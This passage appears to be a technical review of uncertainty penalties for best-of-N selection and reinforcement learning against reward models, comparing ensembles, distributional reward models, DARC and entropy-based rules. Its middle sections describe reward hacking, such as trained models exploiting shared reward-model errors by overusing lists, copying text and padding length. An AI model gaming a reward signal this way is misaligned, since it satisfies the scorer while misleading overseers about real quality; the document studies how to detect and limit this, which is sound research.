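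In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the variance term made a larger difference in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. With noisy labels, it raised the reinforcement learning win rate from 50.8% to 59.0% for the smallest proxies and from 56.2% to 63.1% for the largest. The corresponding gains in best-of-N were 3.6 and 1.5 points. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce whatever the ensemble scores highly, including responses that the original model would almost never write. Best-of-N can only choose among the original model's own samples, which include fewer of the strange responses that a penalty is meant to catch. For the same reason, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, which uses ensemble variance in reinforcement learning, is evidence about training rather than selection.

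### Ensembles with different pre-training seeds

All five proxies in each of Coste's ensembles started from the same pre-trained model. Gleave and Irving had suspected that this makes ensemble members err together. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the idea by pre-training five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text used for training. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

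A "pretrain ensemble" combines five reward models with different pre-training seeds. A "finetune ensemble", much like those of Coste and colleagues, combines five that share a pre-trained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which candidate was best. Given 64 candidate summaries, two of the largest reward models chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pre-trained model, and 26% if they didn't.

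The same tests show how much overestimation each kind of ensemble can detect. When one of the largest reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the winner. Reward models with the same pre-training seed gave these winners an average of 2.63, and those with other seeds gave them 2.35. The other members of a finetune ensemble therefore reveal 0.25 points of overestimation, and those of a pretrain ensemble reveal 0.53. Even the larger figure is probably too low, because all the models learned from the same preference data.

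Eisenstein and colleagues compared the plain mean with the mean minus one standard deviation, a penalty with a fixed weight of 1. They tested N up to 64 for Reddit summaries and up to 32 for dialogue with an assistant. They used a larger T5 reward model to judge how often the selected response was better than an ordinary response from the same language model. The table gives the results for pretrain ensembles at the largest N, as percentages.

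| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.8 |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

Averaging improved on a single model by 2.5 to 5.8 points. Adding the penalty lowered the win rate in five of the six comparisons, by up to 1.9 points, and helped only with the smallest reward models on summaries. With finetune ensembles, averaging gained 1.4 to 2.6 points, and the penalty helped slightly on summaries at the two smaller sizes but hurt in the other four cases. Taking the minimum did worse overall than the other rules.

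The type of ensemble therefore mattered more in these tests than whether the rule penalised disagreement. For the largest models on summaries, switching from a finetune ensemble to a pretrain ensemble raised the win rate of selection by mean score from 87.3% to 90.0%. The pretrain ensemble requires pre-training five language models instead of one.

These results look less favourable to a penalty than those of Coste and colleagues, but the studies differ in several ways. Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences, whose errors are less random than reversed labels. Their N was far smaller, so there was less overoptimisation to prevent (the nominal KL divergence is 3.2 at N = 64 and 8.4 at N = 12,500). They also never tuned the penalty weight. If a weight of 1 was too high, a smaller one might have matched or beaten the mean.

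The judge is another weakness, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it graded and may share some of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the comparison with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. It rated pretrain ensembles significantly better than finetune ensembles on summaries, but not on dialogue.

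### Penalising each model's own uncertainty

Yang and colleagues used a setup close to Coste's, with the same sizes of language model and gold model, 1,000 prompts and 12,500 responses per prompt. Their proxy was a LoRA fine-tune of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and they estimated its uncertainty with a Laplace approximation instead of disagreement among reward models. They subtracted a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from the original proxy's score. Because they did no averaging, any difference from plain best-of-N must come from the penalty.

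Selecting by the unpenalised proxy reward led to overoptimisation at large N. Yang and colleagues report that the penalties considerably improved gold reward over a range of weights. The standard-deviation and variance penalties performed similarly, with perhaps a slight advantage for variance, especially at smaller N. The paper plots the results as curves without numerical tables or significance tests, so this slight advantage is weak evidence for preferring variance.

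They also treat the growing reduction in proxy reward at large N as a sign that the uncertainty estimates work. This is less convincing, because even a penalty based on random numbers would lower proxy reward.

In theory, a Laplace penalty shouldn't help a risk-neutral developer if the reward model's assumptions hold. The penalty still raised gold reward, and a likely reason is that those assumptions don't hold here. The gold model has 100 times as many parameters as the proxy, so the proxy probably can't represent all of the gold model's preferences. A larger proxy might gain less from the same penalty.

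Yang and colleagues then trained several proxies with different seeds and applied the Laplace approximation to each. Averaging the proxies clearly beat using a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved the results further. This comparison isolates the penalty's effect within an ensemble, but the penalty depends only on each proxy's own uncertainty, not on disagreement among the proxies.

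Suppose two proxies each predict a reward with a variance of 1. Their average has a variance of 0.5 whether they score a response at 4 and 4 or at 0 and 8, but the variance between their scores is 0 in the first case and 16 in the second. The further gain therefore suggests that uncertainty within each model contains information that averaging doesn't use. The experiment didn't include a disagreement penalty, so it doesn't show that disagreement between models would have been equally useful.

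Yang and colleagues also discuss ensembles that need fewer computing resources. They cite Shun Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that LoRA ensembles helped best-of-N about as much as ensembles of full models, while ensembles that differ only in the last layer gave limited improvements. This fits the results on pre-training seeds.

### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out exactly what averaging removes and what disagreement can detect. Suppose each of J reward models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the average score then has variance

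σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If all the models are on the same scale and none scores the whole prompt higher than the others do, the expected variance among their scores for a response is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The two expressions add up to σ², so each model's error splits into a part that remains after averaging and a part that appears as disagreement among the models. With five models, the split is as follows.

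| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² |

A disagreement penalty has the weakest signal when the reward models' average score most needs correcting. If the models' errors are strongly correlated, the average is almost as inaccurate as a single model's score, and there is little disagreement to penalise. Disagreement is high when the errors are independent, but the average is then already fairly accurate.

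Adding more models doesn't solve this, because the error variance of the average only falls towards ρσ² as J grows. With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of models would reduce it only from 0.60σ² to 0.50σ². This could be one reason Coste and colleagues gained so little from a fifth proxy.

The remaining error limits what best-of-N can achieve. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected loss in true reward, compared with the best of the N candidates, is at most

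2√(2v log N)

where v is the error variance of the average when the errors are normal. For σ = 1 and N = 32, the bound is 5.3 with one reward model and 2.4 with five independent ones. With five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 5.1. These are upper limits and the actual loss may be much smaller, but they show how little protection five similar models provide.

Reward models' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If five reward models all score a response at 8, its true reward might be 8, or it might be 5, with every model overestimating it by 3. The scores and their variance are the same in both cases. Telling the two apart requires either outside information, such as a check of the answer, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

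Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors of this kind when they used pretrain ensembles for reinforcement learning. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue responses in the human preference data, but roughly 50% of the language model's responses after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and included longer passages copied from the original post. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the chances of error. In each case, language models trained against the individual ensemble members changed in similar ways, so averaging the members' scores could not prevent the shift.

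Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, disagreement can be low for the unfamiliar responses that a penalty is supposed to catch. These shifts come from training, and best-of-N would probably produce milder ones because it can't make lists more common among the candidates. But if every reward model overrates lists, best-of-N will still tend to choose a list over a better plain answer, and the disagreement penalty won't prevent this.

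One alternative to penalising disagreement is to give the models unequal weights. Afrin and Shihab point out that the error variance of a weighted average is smallest when the weights are proportional to Γ⁻¹1, where Γ is the matrix of error variances and covariances and 1 is a column of ones. Suppose three models each have an error variance of 1, the first two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the third's errors are independent of both. The best weights are 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47, which reduce the error variance from 0.51 under equal weights to 0.47. The two correlated models together get only slightly more weight than the third, but the weighting doesn't remove an error that all three share.

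Using these weights requires an estimate of the errors, which requires a separate measure of quality. A gold reward model can serve as this measure, but it is imperfect. If its errors are independent of the other models' errors, they add the same amount to every reward model's measured error on a given response, so they look like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two measures of quality can correct for this if their errors are unrelated, for example an exact answer checker and a language-model judge. The developer calculates each reward model's error against both measures and uses the covariance between the two sets of errors, so that the noise in each measure cancels on average. A gold model trained on the same data as the reward models creates the opposite problem, because any mistake it shares with them disappears from the measured error.

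In the earlier experiments, Coste and Yang both measured quality with the same gold model that had produced the training labels, so their results can't reveal the gold model's own errors about human preferences. Their proxy reward models, like those of Eisenstein and colleagues, were also small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters. Afrin and Shihab ran more varied tests, with ensemble members from three model families, responses from two language models and a separate Llama-family model to measure quality. They report that these tests support their theory and that disagreement becomes a less reliable warning of error as N grows.

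## Does penalising the spread of a predicted reward distribution help?

A single reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response also provides a spread to penalise, without the need for an ensemble. But this spread mostly reflects variation in the ratings, so a low spread may mean only that raters agree about a response, not that it is better.

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast. Half the raters give a bold toast a 5 and half give it a 3, while every rater gives a conventional toast 3.9. The means are 4.0 and 3.9, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0, so a standard-deviation penalty selects the conventional toast at any weight above 0.1. If the predictions are right and the true reward is the average rating, this choice loses 0.1 points. The penalty can raise average quality only if the scorer tends to overrate contested responses. This might happen because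 averages are harder to learn where raters disagree, and best-of-N tends to select candidates whose averages the scorer has overestimated.

### Diffusion Reward Models

Wang and colleagues ranked the same candidates with and without a spread penalty. Their reward model refines random noise into a reward in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of rewards with mean μ and standard deviation σ. One version predicts 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and another predicts a single reward.

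At each step, a network of about 12 million parameters estimates the remaining noise twice, once with and once without the vector that a frozen 7.5-billion-parameter language model produces for the prompt and response. The method combines the estimates as (without) + 7 × (with − without) and removes part of the result.

Scoring a response takes about 64 milliseconds, compared with 39 for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model. Drawing 32 samples instead of one adds about a millisecond.

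The factor of 7 makes σ harder to interpret. A factor of 1 follows the distribution that the network learned, while a larger factor exaggerates the influence of the prompt and response. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the best response, the 19-attribute version scored 65.6% with a factor of 7 and 57.6% with a factor of 1. More denoising steps should also follow the learned distribution more closely, but accuracy fell to 49.4% with 100 steps. σ depends on these settings, and the ones that rank responses best are not the ones that reproduce the learned distribution most closely.

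For best-of-N, Wang and colleagues ranked candidates by μ − 0.4σ on two benchmarks. PPE Correctness has 2,555 prompts in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, each with 32 responses that a program can check. RMB tests whether a reward model can pick the more helpful or less harmful response. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the PPE figures are averages over five tasks.

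| Benchmark | Candidates | Mean only | With penalty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 2 | 51.211 | 51.274 | 0.063 |
| PPE Correctness | 4 | 54.328 | 54.445 | 0.117 |
| PPE Correctness | 8 | 56.236 | 56.401 | 0.165 |
| PPE Correctness | 16 | 57.381 | 57.556 | 0.175 |
| PPE Correctness | 32 | 57.637 | 57.797 | 0.160 |
| RMB harmlessness | 2 | 74.478 | 74.717 | 0.239 |
| RMB harmlessness | 3 | 62.493 | 62.791 | 0.298 |
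| RMB helpfulness | 2 | 79.991 | 80.275 | 0.284 |
| RMB helpfulness | 3 | 68.231 | 68.611 | 0.380 |

The penalty helped in every row, but the gains are tiny and have no confidence intervals. On 2,555 prompts, 0.16 points is a net gain of about four correct answers. The evidence would be strongest if the penalty changed the outcome on only four prompts and improved all four, but a penalty with no real effect would still improve all four one time in 16. If the penalty instead corrected twelve answers and made eight correct answers wrong, the standard error of the net gain would be about 4.5 answers, which is larger than the gain.

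Random variation between runs is also close to this size. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten random seeds, the overall PPE Correctness score had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Their abstention experiment also ranks candidates by the mean, and it starts from an average accuracy of 57.75% on the same five tasks. This is closer to the penalised score in the table than to the mean-only score, although the number of candidates may differ.

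The nine positive results are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because the five PPE rows reuse the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues report results for only one weight, 0.4, and give no reason for choosing it. If they chose it after looking at these benchmarks, the gains are probably overstated.

Another limitation is that accuracy under the plain mean was still rising at 32 candidates, so there was no overoptimisation for a penalty to prevent. The case for a penalty is strongest at values of N where accuracy has started to fall. The PPE results are compatible with a small benefit or none.

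The RMB gains are larger, even though those tests have only two or three candidates, possibly because σ contains more information about what people like than about which answer is correct. That explanation would fit the evidence that the model's predicted distributions partly follow disagreement among raters, but the differences are too small to establish it.

### Abstaining on doubtful prompts

The same reward samples were more useful for deciding when not to answer than for penalising scores. Discarding the 30% most uncertain prompts, which raised average PPE accuracy by 2.8 points, also raised best-of-N accuracy on RMB from 65.7% to 72.2% for helpfulness and from 61.2% to 68.2% for harmlessness. These gains are more than ten times those from the penalty.

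The comparison makes abstention look better than it is, because a system that discards 30% of its prompts gives no answer to the users who sent them. On the helpfulness test, abstaining lowers the share of all prompts with a correct choice from 65.7% to 50.5%, since the original choice was right on about 51% of the discarded prompts.

Abstention also requires less of the uncertainty estimate, which doesn't have to identify a better candidate. If the runner-up has a 45% chance of being better than the winner, the selection is very doubtful, but the winner is still the better choice. The benefit of abstaining varied by task. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.7% when Wang and colleagues discarded 20% of the prompts, but fell to 62.9% when they discarded 30%.

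### Choosing under rater disagreement

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, set out to avoid responses that divide raters. They start from a lower confidence bound on a response's average rating. If n raters score each of K candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true average is at least

m − cs√(log(K/δ)/n) − c(b − a)log(K/δ)/n

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the candidate's ratings, a and b are the ends of the rating scale, and c is a constant. The last term is the same for all candidates, so the candidate with the highest bound also has the highest m − λs, where λ = c√(log(K/δ)/n).

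In this derivation, disagreement matters only because it makes the average harder to estimate. For eight candidates and δ = 0.05, λ is about 1.0c with five raters and 0.1c with 500. A contested response with hundreds of ratings therefore receives only a small penalty, which is right if the aim is to pick the response with the highest average.

The main DARC rule instead penalises disagreement no matter how many raters there are. It picks the candidate with the highest

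V = −(1/β) log(average of e^(−βr))

where r is a rating and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the score that exponential utility leads to. There are also two variants:

- DARC-τ picks the highest V among candidates for which m − V is no more than a limit τ. If no candidate meets the limit, it considers all of them.
- DARC-ε takes all candidates whose V is within ε of the highest and picks the one with the lowest standard deviation.

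An invented example with four raters shows how the rules differ.

| Response | Ratings from raters 1 to 4 | Mean | V (β = 1) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.50 | 4.38 | 3.00 |
| B | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7.00 | 6.76 | 0.82 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 6 | 6.75 | 6.64 | 0.50 |

Ranking by the mean selects A, and ranking by V selects B. DARC-ε with ε = 0.2 selects C, although no rater scored C above B and one scored it lower. Ranking by V alone can't produce this mistake, because raising a rating always raises V. DARC-ε can, because it makes the final choice by standard deviation, but ε limits how far the selected response's V can fall below the highest V.

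Few developers have several ratings for every candidate, so Zou and colleagues estimate disagreement without raters. They make small changes to each response that preserve its style, score every version with a reward model, and use the standard deviation of the scores as the estimate. With 4 to 16 versions per response, this adds about 1.5% to 3.2% to the total running time.

This figure measures how sensitive the reward model is to wording, so Zou and colleagues compared it with disagreement among raters. The rank correlation was 0.65, or 0.41 after they controlled for reward and response length. Of the 100 prompts with the highest estimated disagreement, 64 were also among the 100 with the most actual disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance.

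Zou and colleagues made this comparison on one response per prompt, the one that plain best-of-N selected. It shows that the estimate can be used to identify contested prompts, but not contested candidates for the same prompt, which is what reranking requires. They describe the estimate as a screening signal, not a calibrated measure of disagreement.

Tests of these rules used responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to two sets of general instructions, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. Compared with plain best-of-N, DARC-ε reduced the average reward-model score by 0.07 to 0.14 and the estimated disagreement by 16% to 25%. On the 20% of prompts with the highest estimated disagreement, the reward-model score fell by 0.09 to 0.30.

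DARC-ε minimises the same disagreement estimate that the evaluation uses, so the lower disagreement isn't evidence of better responses. The same problem affects the combined score that Zou and colleagues report, which subtracts twice the estimated disagreement from the average reward.

In another test with three reward models, the response that DARC-ε chose scored higher than the plain choice on 296 of 500 prompts, the same on 168 and lower on 36. Both rules probably chose the same response on the tied prompts. Again, the reward models used for selection also scored the chosen responses.

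Human ratings on MT-Bench are more informative. In the table, the contested prompts are the 20% with the most disagreement, and the "worst tenth" is the average score on the lowest-scoring 10% of prompts.

| Method | Mean rating, all prompts | Disagreement, all prompts | Worst tenth, all prompts | Mean rating, contested prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-N | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 | 7.62 |
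| DeAL | 7.83 | 0.72 | 7.08 | 7.99 |
| Yu and colleagues' penalty | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 | 7.81 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 | 8.18 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 | 8.11 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 | 8.34 |

All three DARC rules raised the average human rating, even though they slightly lowered the reward score. Choosing less contested responses would not by itself be expected to raise the average. A likely explanation is that a high spread also indicates an unreliable average, whether that average comes from a handful of raters or from a reward model whose scores shift with small changes in wording.

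The gains extended beyond contested prompts. Compared with plain best-of-N, DARC-ε raised the average rating by 0.72 on the contested fifth of prompts and by about 0.47 on the rest. Zou and colleagues describe the gains as concentrated on high-disagreement prompts, but they measure this with a score that subtracts disagreement, and those prompts have more disagreement to remove.

A method can also improve the average rating without lowering disagreement. DeAL, which looks ahead during generation to find text with a high reward, increased disagreement and still matched the average rating of the main DARC rule. DARC's advantage over DeAL is clearer in the worst tenth and on contested prompts.

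The main comparison gives no intervals for these ratings, and two of its combined scores don't match the other figures. On contested prompts, the reported scores are 7.00 for DARC and 7.34 for DARC-ε, but the mean rating minus twice the disagreement is 6.70 for DARC and 7.04 for DARC-ε. The recalculated scores are still well above the 5.62 for plain best-of-N.

The benefit also depended on the language model. With a model trained by rDPO, a method designed for noisy preference labels, DARC-ε barely changed the average rating over all prompts (8.15 against 8.17) but raised the average on contested prompts from 8.25 to 8.72.

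### Penalties tested only in training

The other experiments used a spread penalty to train a language model, not to choose among finished responses. Dorka proposed an earlier version of the DARC idea in 2024. He scores a response by averaging the exponential utility described above over 19 predicted quantiles, from the 5% to the 95% level.

This score can miss risks that fall below its lowest quantile. If a response has a 3% chance of a terrible rating, all 19 quantiles can still be high. A developer worried about rare but dangerous answers would need lower quantiles.

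Dorka used reinforcement learning to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models on a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Both used his reward model, one to maximise expected reward and the other to maximise expected utility. The two ended with similar expected rewards, but the model trained on expected utility had higher predicted rewards at the 5% to 25% quantiles. These figures come from the same reward model that guided the training, so they show that training shifted the predicted distribution as intended, but not that people would have found fewer responses terrible. Dorka suggests using the distributions to guide search during decoding, but leaves this to future work.

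Sun and colleagues penalise the overlap between reward distributions instead of the standard deviation. If two responses have normally distributed rewards with the same σ and means d apart, the overlap of their distributions is

e^(−d²/(8σ²))

With σ = 2 and d = 10, the overlap is 0.04, so the order of the two responses is clear. With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the overlap is 0.88, so the order is doubtful even though σ is much smaller. This is a good argument for using overlap to compare two responses, but the penalty uses a response's average overlap with many others.

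In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and GPT-4o-mini compared its responses with those of GPT-4o. The Qwen model's win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps with the overlap penalty, and at 49.1% after 640 steps with an ordinary reward model. Without the penalty, the distributional reward model performed about as well as the ordinary one, so the penalty seems to account for most of the improvement.

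Penalising σ worked less well than penalising overlap. But overlap lies between 0 and 1, while σ has no upper limit, so the same weight can penalise one much more heavily than the other. Sun and colleagues report results at several weights only for the overlap penalty, so it is unclear how well a tuned σ penalty would have done.

The result is unlikely to carry over to best-of-N, where an overrated response can have little overlap with the others. Suppose the other responses all have a mean of 0 and σ = 1. A typical candidate with the same distribution has an overlap of 1, while one with a mistaken mean of 6 and σ = 1 has an overlap of 0.01. With the weight of 10 that Sun and colleagues used in training, the typical candidate loses 10 points and the overrated one about 0.1, which widens the overrated candidate's lead from 6 points to almost 16.

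Another of their experiments shows that low uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean a better response. They reversed the labels on a growing share of the training pairs. The model's average uncertainty rose as the share approached one half, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preferences. A reward model that has learned consistently wrong preferences can therefore give bad responses high scores with little uncertainty, and a penalty would barely lower those scores.

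## Does penalising entropy help?

A limited search found no published experiment that tests whether subtracting the entropy of a scorer's predicted ratings helps in best-of-N selection, so the question is still open. The search did not cover all the work on categorical reward models and generative verifiers, so such a test may exist. To test this directly, researchers could score the same candidates with a judge that assigns a probability to each rating. They would select once by expected rating and once by expected rating minus λH, where H is the entropy and λ is the penalty weight, then compare the true reward of the two choices.

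Related experiments test whether a judge's entropy can be used to detect its mistakes, and whether a language model's confidence in its own response is a good reason to choose that response.

### Judges that predict a distribution of ratings

Many judges already produce the data needed to test an entropy penalty directly. *TrustJudge* (2025) scores a response by the expected value of the judge's rating distribution instead of the most likely rating. The most likely rating is 4 whether the judge gives 4 a probability of 0.5 or 0.99, so using it alone discards information. *TrustJudge* describes the entropy of the distribution as the ambiguity of the judgement, but its score includes no entropy penalty.

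*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that when judges write out their reasoning before giving a rating, their distributions often become sharper and the mean moves close to the most likely rating. An entropy penalty then differs little between candidates. If a judge on a five-point scale gives its most likely rating a probability of 0.99 for every candidate, all the entropies lie between 0.056 and 0.070 nats. With a weight of 1, the penalty could overturn a lead of at most 0.014 points.

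Other work uses a judge's uncertainty for different decisions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) tests ways of flagging unreliable verdicts from a panel of judges that compare two responses. One baseline takes the entropy of the judges' average probability that the first response wins. Like any total entropy, this can't separate disagreement among the judges from doubt they all share. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses a reward model's internal uncertainty to decide when the model should reason in writing, and a separate score to select among the resulting lines of reasoning. Its largest version (32 billion parameters) averaged 79.2% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. That result can't show whether an uncertainty penalty would help, because the method uses more computation on doubtful cases instead of lowering their scores.

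### Does a judge's entropy reveal its mistakes?

An entropy penalty can help only if entropy is related to error. *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo et al., 2025) tested this for a judge that checks solutions to competition maths problems one step at a time. The judge was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, a language model specialised in mathematics. It checked 1,152 steps from 150 problems, of which human annotators marked 129 as containing an error.

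The judge's answer for each step was a single verdict sampled at a low temperature, which makes its output nearly deterministic. Ye and colleagues then measured the judge's uncertainty as follows.

1. The judge writes ten critiques of the step at a higher temperature, each ending in "yes" (there is an error) or "no".
2. The method groups the critiques by verdict and adds up the probabilities that the judge gave to "yes" and "no".
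3. It rescales the totals to add up to 1 and takes their entropy.

If the totals are 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the entropy is 0.61 nats. Ye and colleagues call this measure CoT entropy, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", meaning written reasoning. They compared it with several alternatives using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. An uninformative measure scores about 0.5.

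| Uncertainty measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| CoT entropy | 0.680 |
| Difference in meaning among critiques (MiniLM) | 0.661 |
| Difference in meaning among critiques (NV-Embed) | 0.616 |
| Random numbers | 0.521 |
| Naive entropy | 0.408 |
| P(True) | 0.329 |

MiniLM and NV-Embed are models that turn texts into vectors that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. For P(True), the judge is shown the ten alternatives and then estimates how likely its own verdict is to be right. Naive entropy averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the critiques, without grouping them by verdict. It did worse than random numbers, probably because it mostly measures variation in wording. A judge can phrase the same objection in many ways while assigning a high probability to the step being wrong.

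Entropy over verdicts was moderately informative, but entropy over the words of the critiques was misleading, so the choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of entropy.

Ye and colleagues also split the entropy over verdicts into two parts, treating the critiques as members of an ensemble. Disagreement between critiques, which they call epistemic, detected mistakes almost as well as the total. The uncertainty remaining within each critique was less useful. But all the critiques came from one model, so neither part can reveal a mistake that every critique repeats.

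For an entropy penalty to help best-of-N, entropy has to be high where the judge overrates a response. The judge in this experiment mostly made the opposite mistake, reporting errors in correct steps. Its accuracy was 77.4%, lower than the 88.9% it would have achieved by never reporting an error. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real errors it found with the share of its error reports that were correct, was 0.400. Together, these figures imply about 218 false alarms and 42 missed errors, so roughly five out of six wrong verdicts were false alarms.

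Subtracting entropy in such cases would lower scores that are already too low. As shown earlier in the formulas for yes/no verifiers, a penalty on a yes/no verdict can also favour a step that the judge rates as almost certainly wrong.

The experiment pools steps from different problems, so it doesn't show whether entropy can separate good and bad candidates for the same problem. Ye and colleagues used entropy to set aside uncertain verdicts, which improved the F1 score on the rest, and left its use in search to future work.

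### Weighting rules by their entropy

*ENCORE* (2025) applies an entropy penalty to the rules in a safety reward model rather than to the responses. The model rates each response on several rules and combines the ratings into one score, giving less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy.

Suppose response A gets 5 on the first rule and 3 on the second, and response B gets 3 and 5. With equal weights, both score 4. If the second rule's ratings have higher entropy and its weight falls to 0.3, A scores 4.4 and B scores 3.6. A wins because it does better on the rule with more weight. *ENCORE* uses the same weights for every candidate, so it changes how the expected reward is calculated but doesn't penalise uncertainty about a particular response.

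### Choosing by the generator's confidence

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) tests entropy in best-of-N selection without a reward model. It ranks responses by several measures of the generating model's confidence, including the negative entropy of its next-token probabilities, averaged over the response. The response with the highest value on this measure has the lowest average entropy.

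Their preferred measure, self-certainty, instead compares each next-token distribution with a uniform one:

self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢ(j))

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, V is the vocabulary size, and pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gave token j at position i. The value is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, averaged over positions. It is zero if all tokens are equally likely and rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated.

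Entropy weights each token by its probability, so very unlikely tokens barely affect it. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so it depends heavily on how close the unlikely tokens' probabilities are to zero. The two measures can rank the same distributions differently, as in this example with a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
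| 0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |
| 0.9, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.43 | 1.19 |

The model is more certain in the second case when measured by entropy, where one token is clearly the most likely, but more certain in the first when measured by self-certainty, where two tokens are about equally likely and the others have almost no probability.

Kang and colleagues compared the measures on LiveBench-Math, a set of maths problems released after the language model they used, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Selection by self-certainty kept improving as N rose to 64, while selection by every other measure, including negative entropy, levelled off or got worse after N = 16. The other measures also tended to give longer responses higher scores, whereas self-certainty was largely unrelated to length.

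Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen tokens were on average. Selecting for low perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had begun to repeat itself.

In one example, a shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that price. One response correctly calculates $64 and has a self-certainty of 17.81. Another assumes that each glass costs 60% of the one before, arrives at $12.50 and has a self-certainty of 17.13. The more confident response is correct in this case, but the gap is small.

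### Confidence against votes and reward models

Selecting answers by self-certainty is less accurate than choosing the most common answer. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with N = 64, in percent. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response with an answer | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
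| Lowest perplexity | 87.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Highest self-certainty | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Majority vote | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |
| Borda vote (p = 1.2) | 91.0 | 64.1 | 50.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 89.9 | – | 39.6 |
| Process reward model | 95.2 | – | 48.6 |

On MATH, choosing the most confident response gained 7.6 points over taking the first answer, but a majority vote gained 14.3.

Kang and colleagues therefore combine the two. They rank the N responses by self-certainty, and a response with rank r gives its answer (N − r + 1)^p votes. The answer with the most votes wins. With p = 0, this is a majority vote, and with a very large p, the top-ranked response's answer always wins. They call the method Borda voting, after a traditional system that awards points by rank.

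Suppose the most confident of four responses gives answer A, the next two give B and the last gives C. B wins by 6.0 votes to 5.3 when p = 1.2, but A wins by 16 to 13 when p = 2. On MATH, the best p rose from 0.5 at N = 8 to 1.2 at N = 64.

The gain over a plain majority vote is small, at most 0.7 points in the table. A p of 1.2 was also the best value at N = 64 on MATH, so the comparison there favours Borda voting, although Kang and colleagues recommend tuning p on separate validation questions. Confidence seems to add a little information to the count of answers, but most of the improvement over a single response comes from counting.

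Voting isn't possible when every response is different, as in writing code. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, self-certainty beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, with both language models tested. Confidence may therefore be more useful for open-ended tasks, where the alternative is a single response or a reward model.

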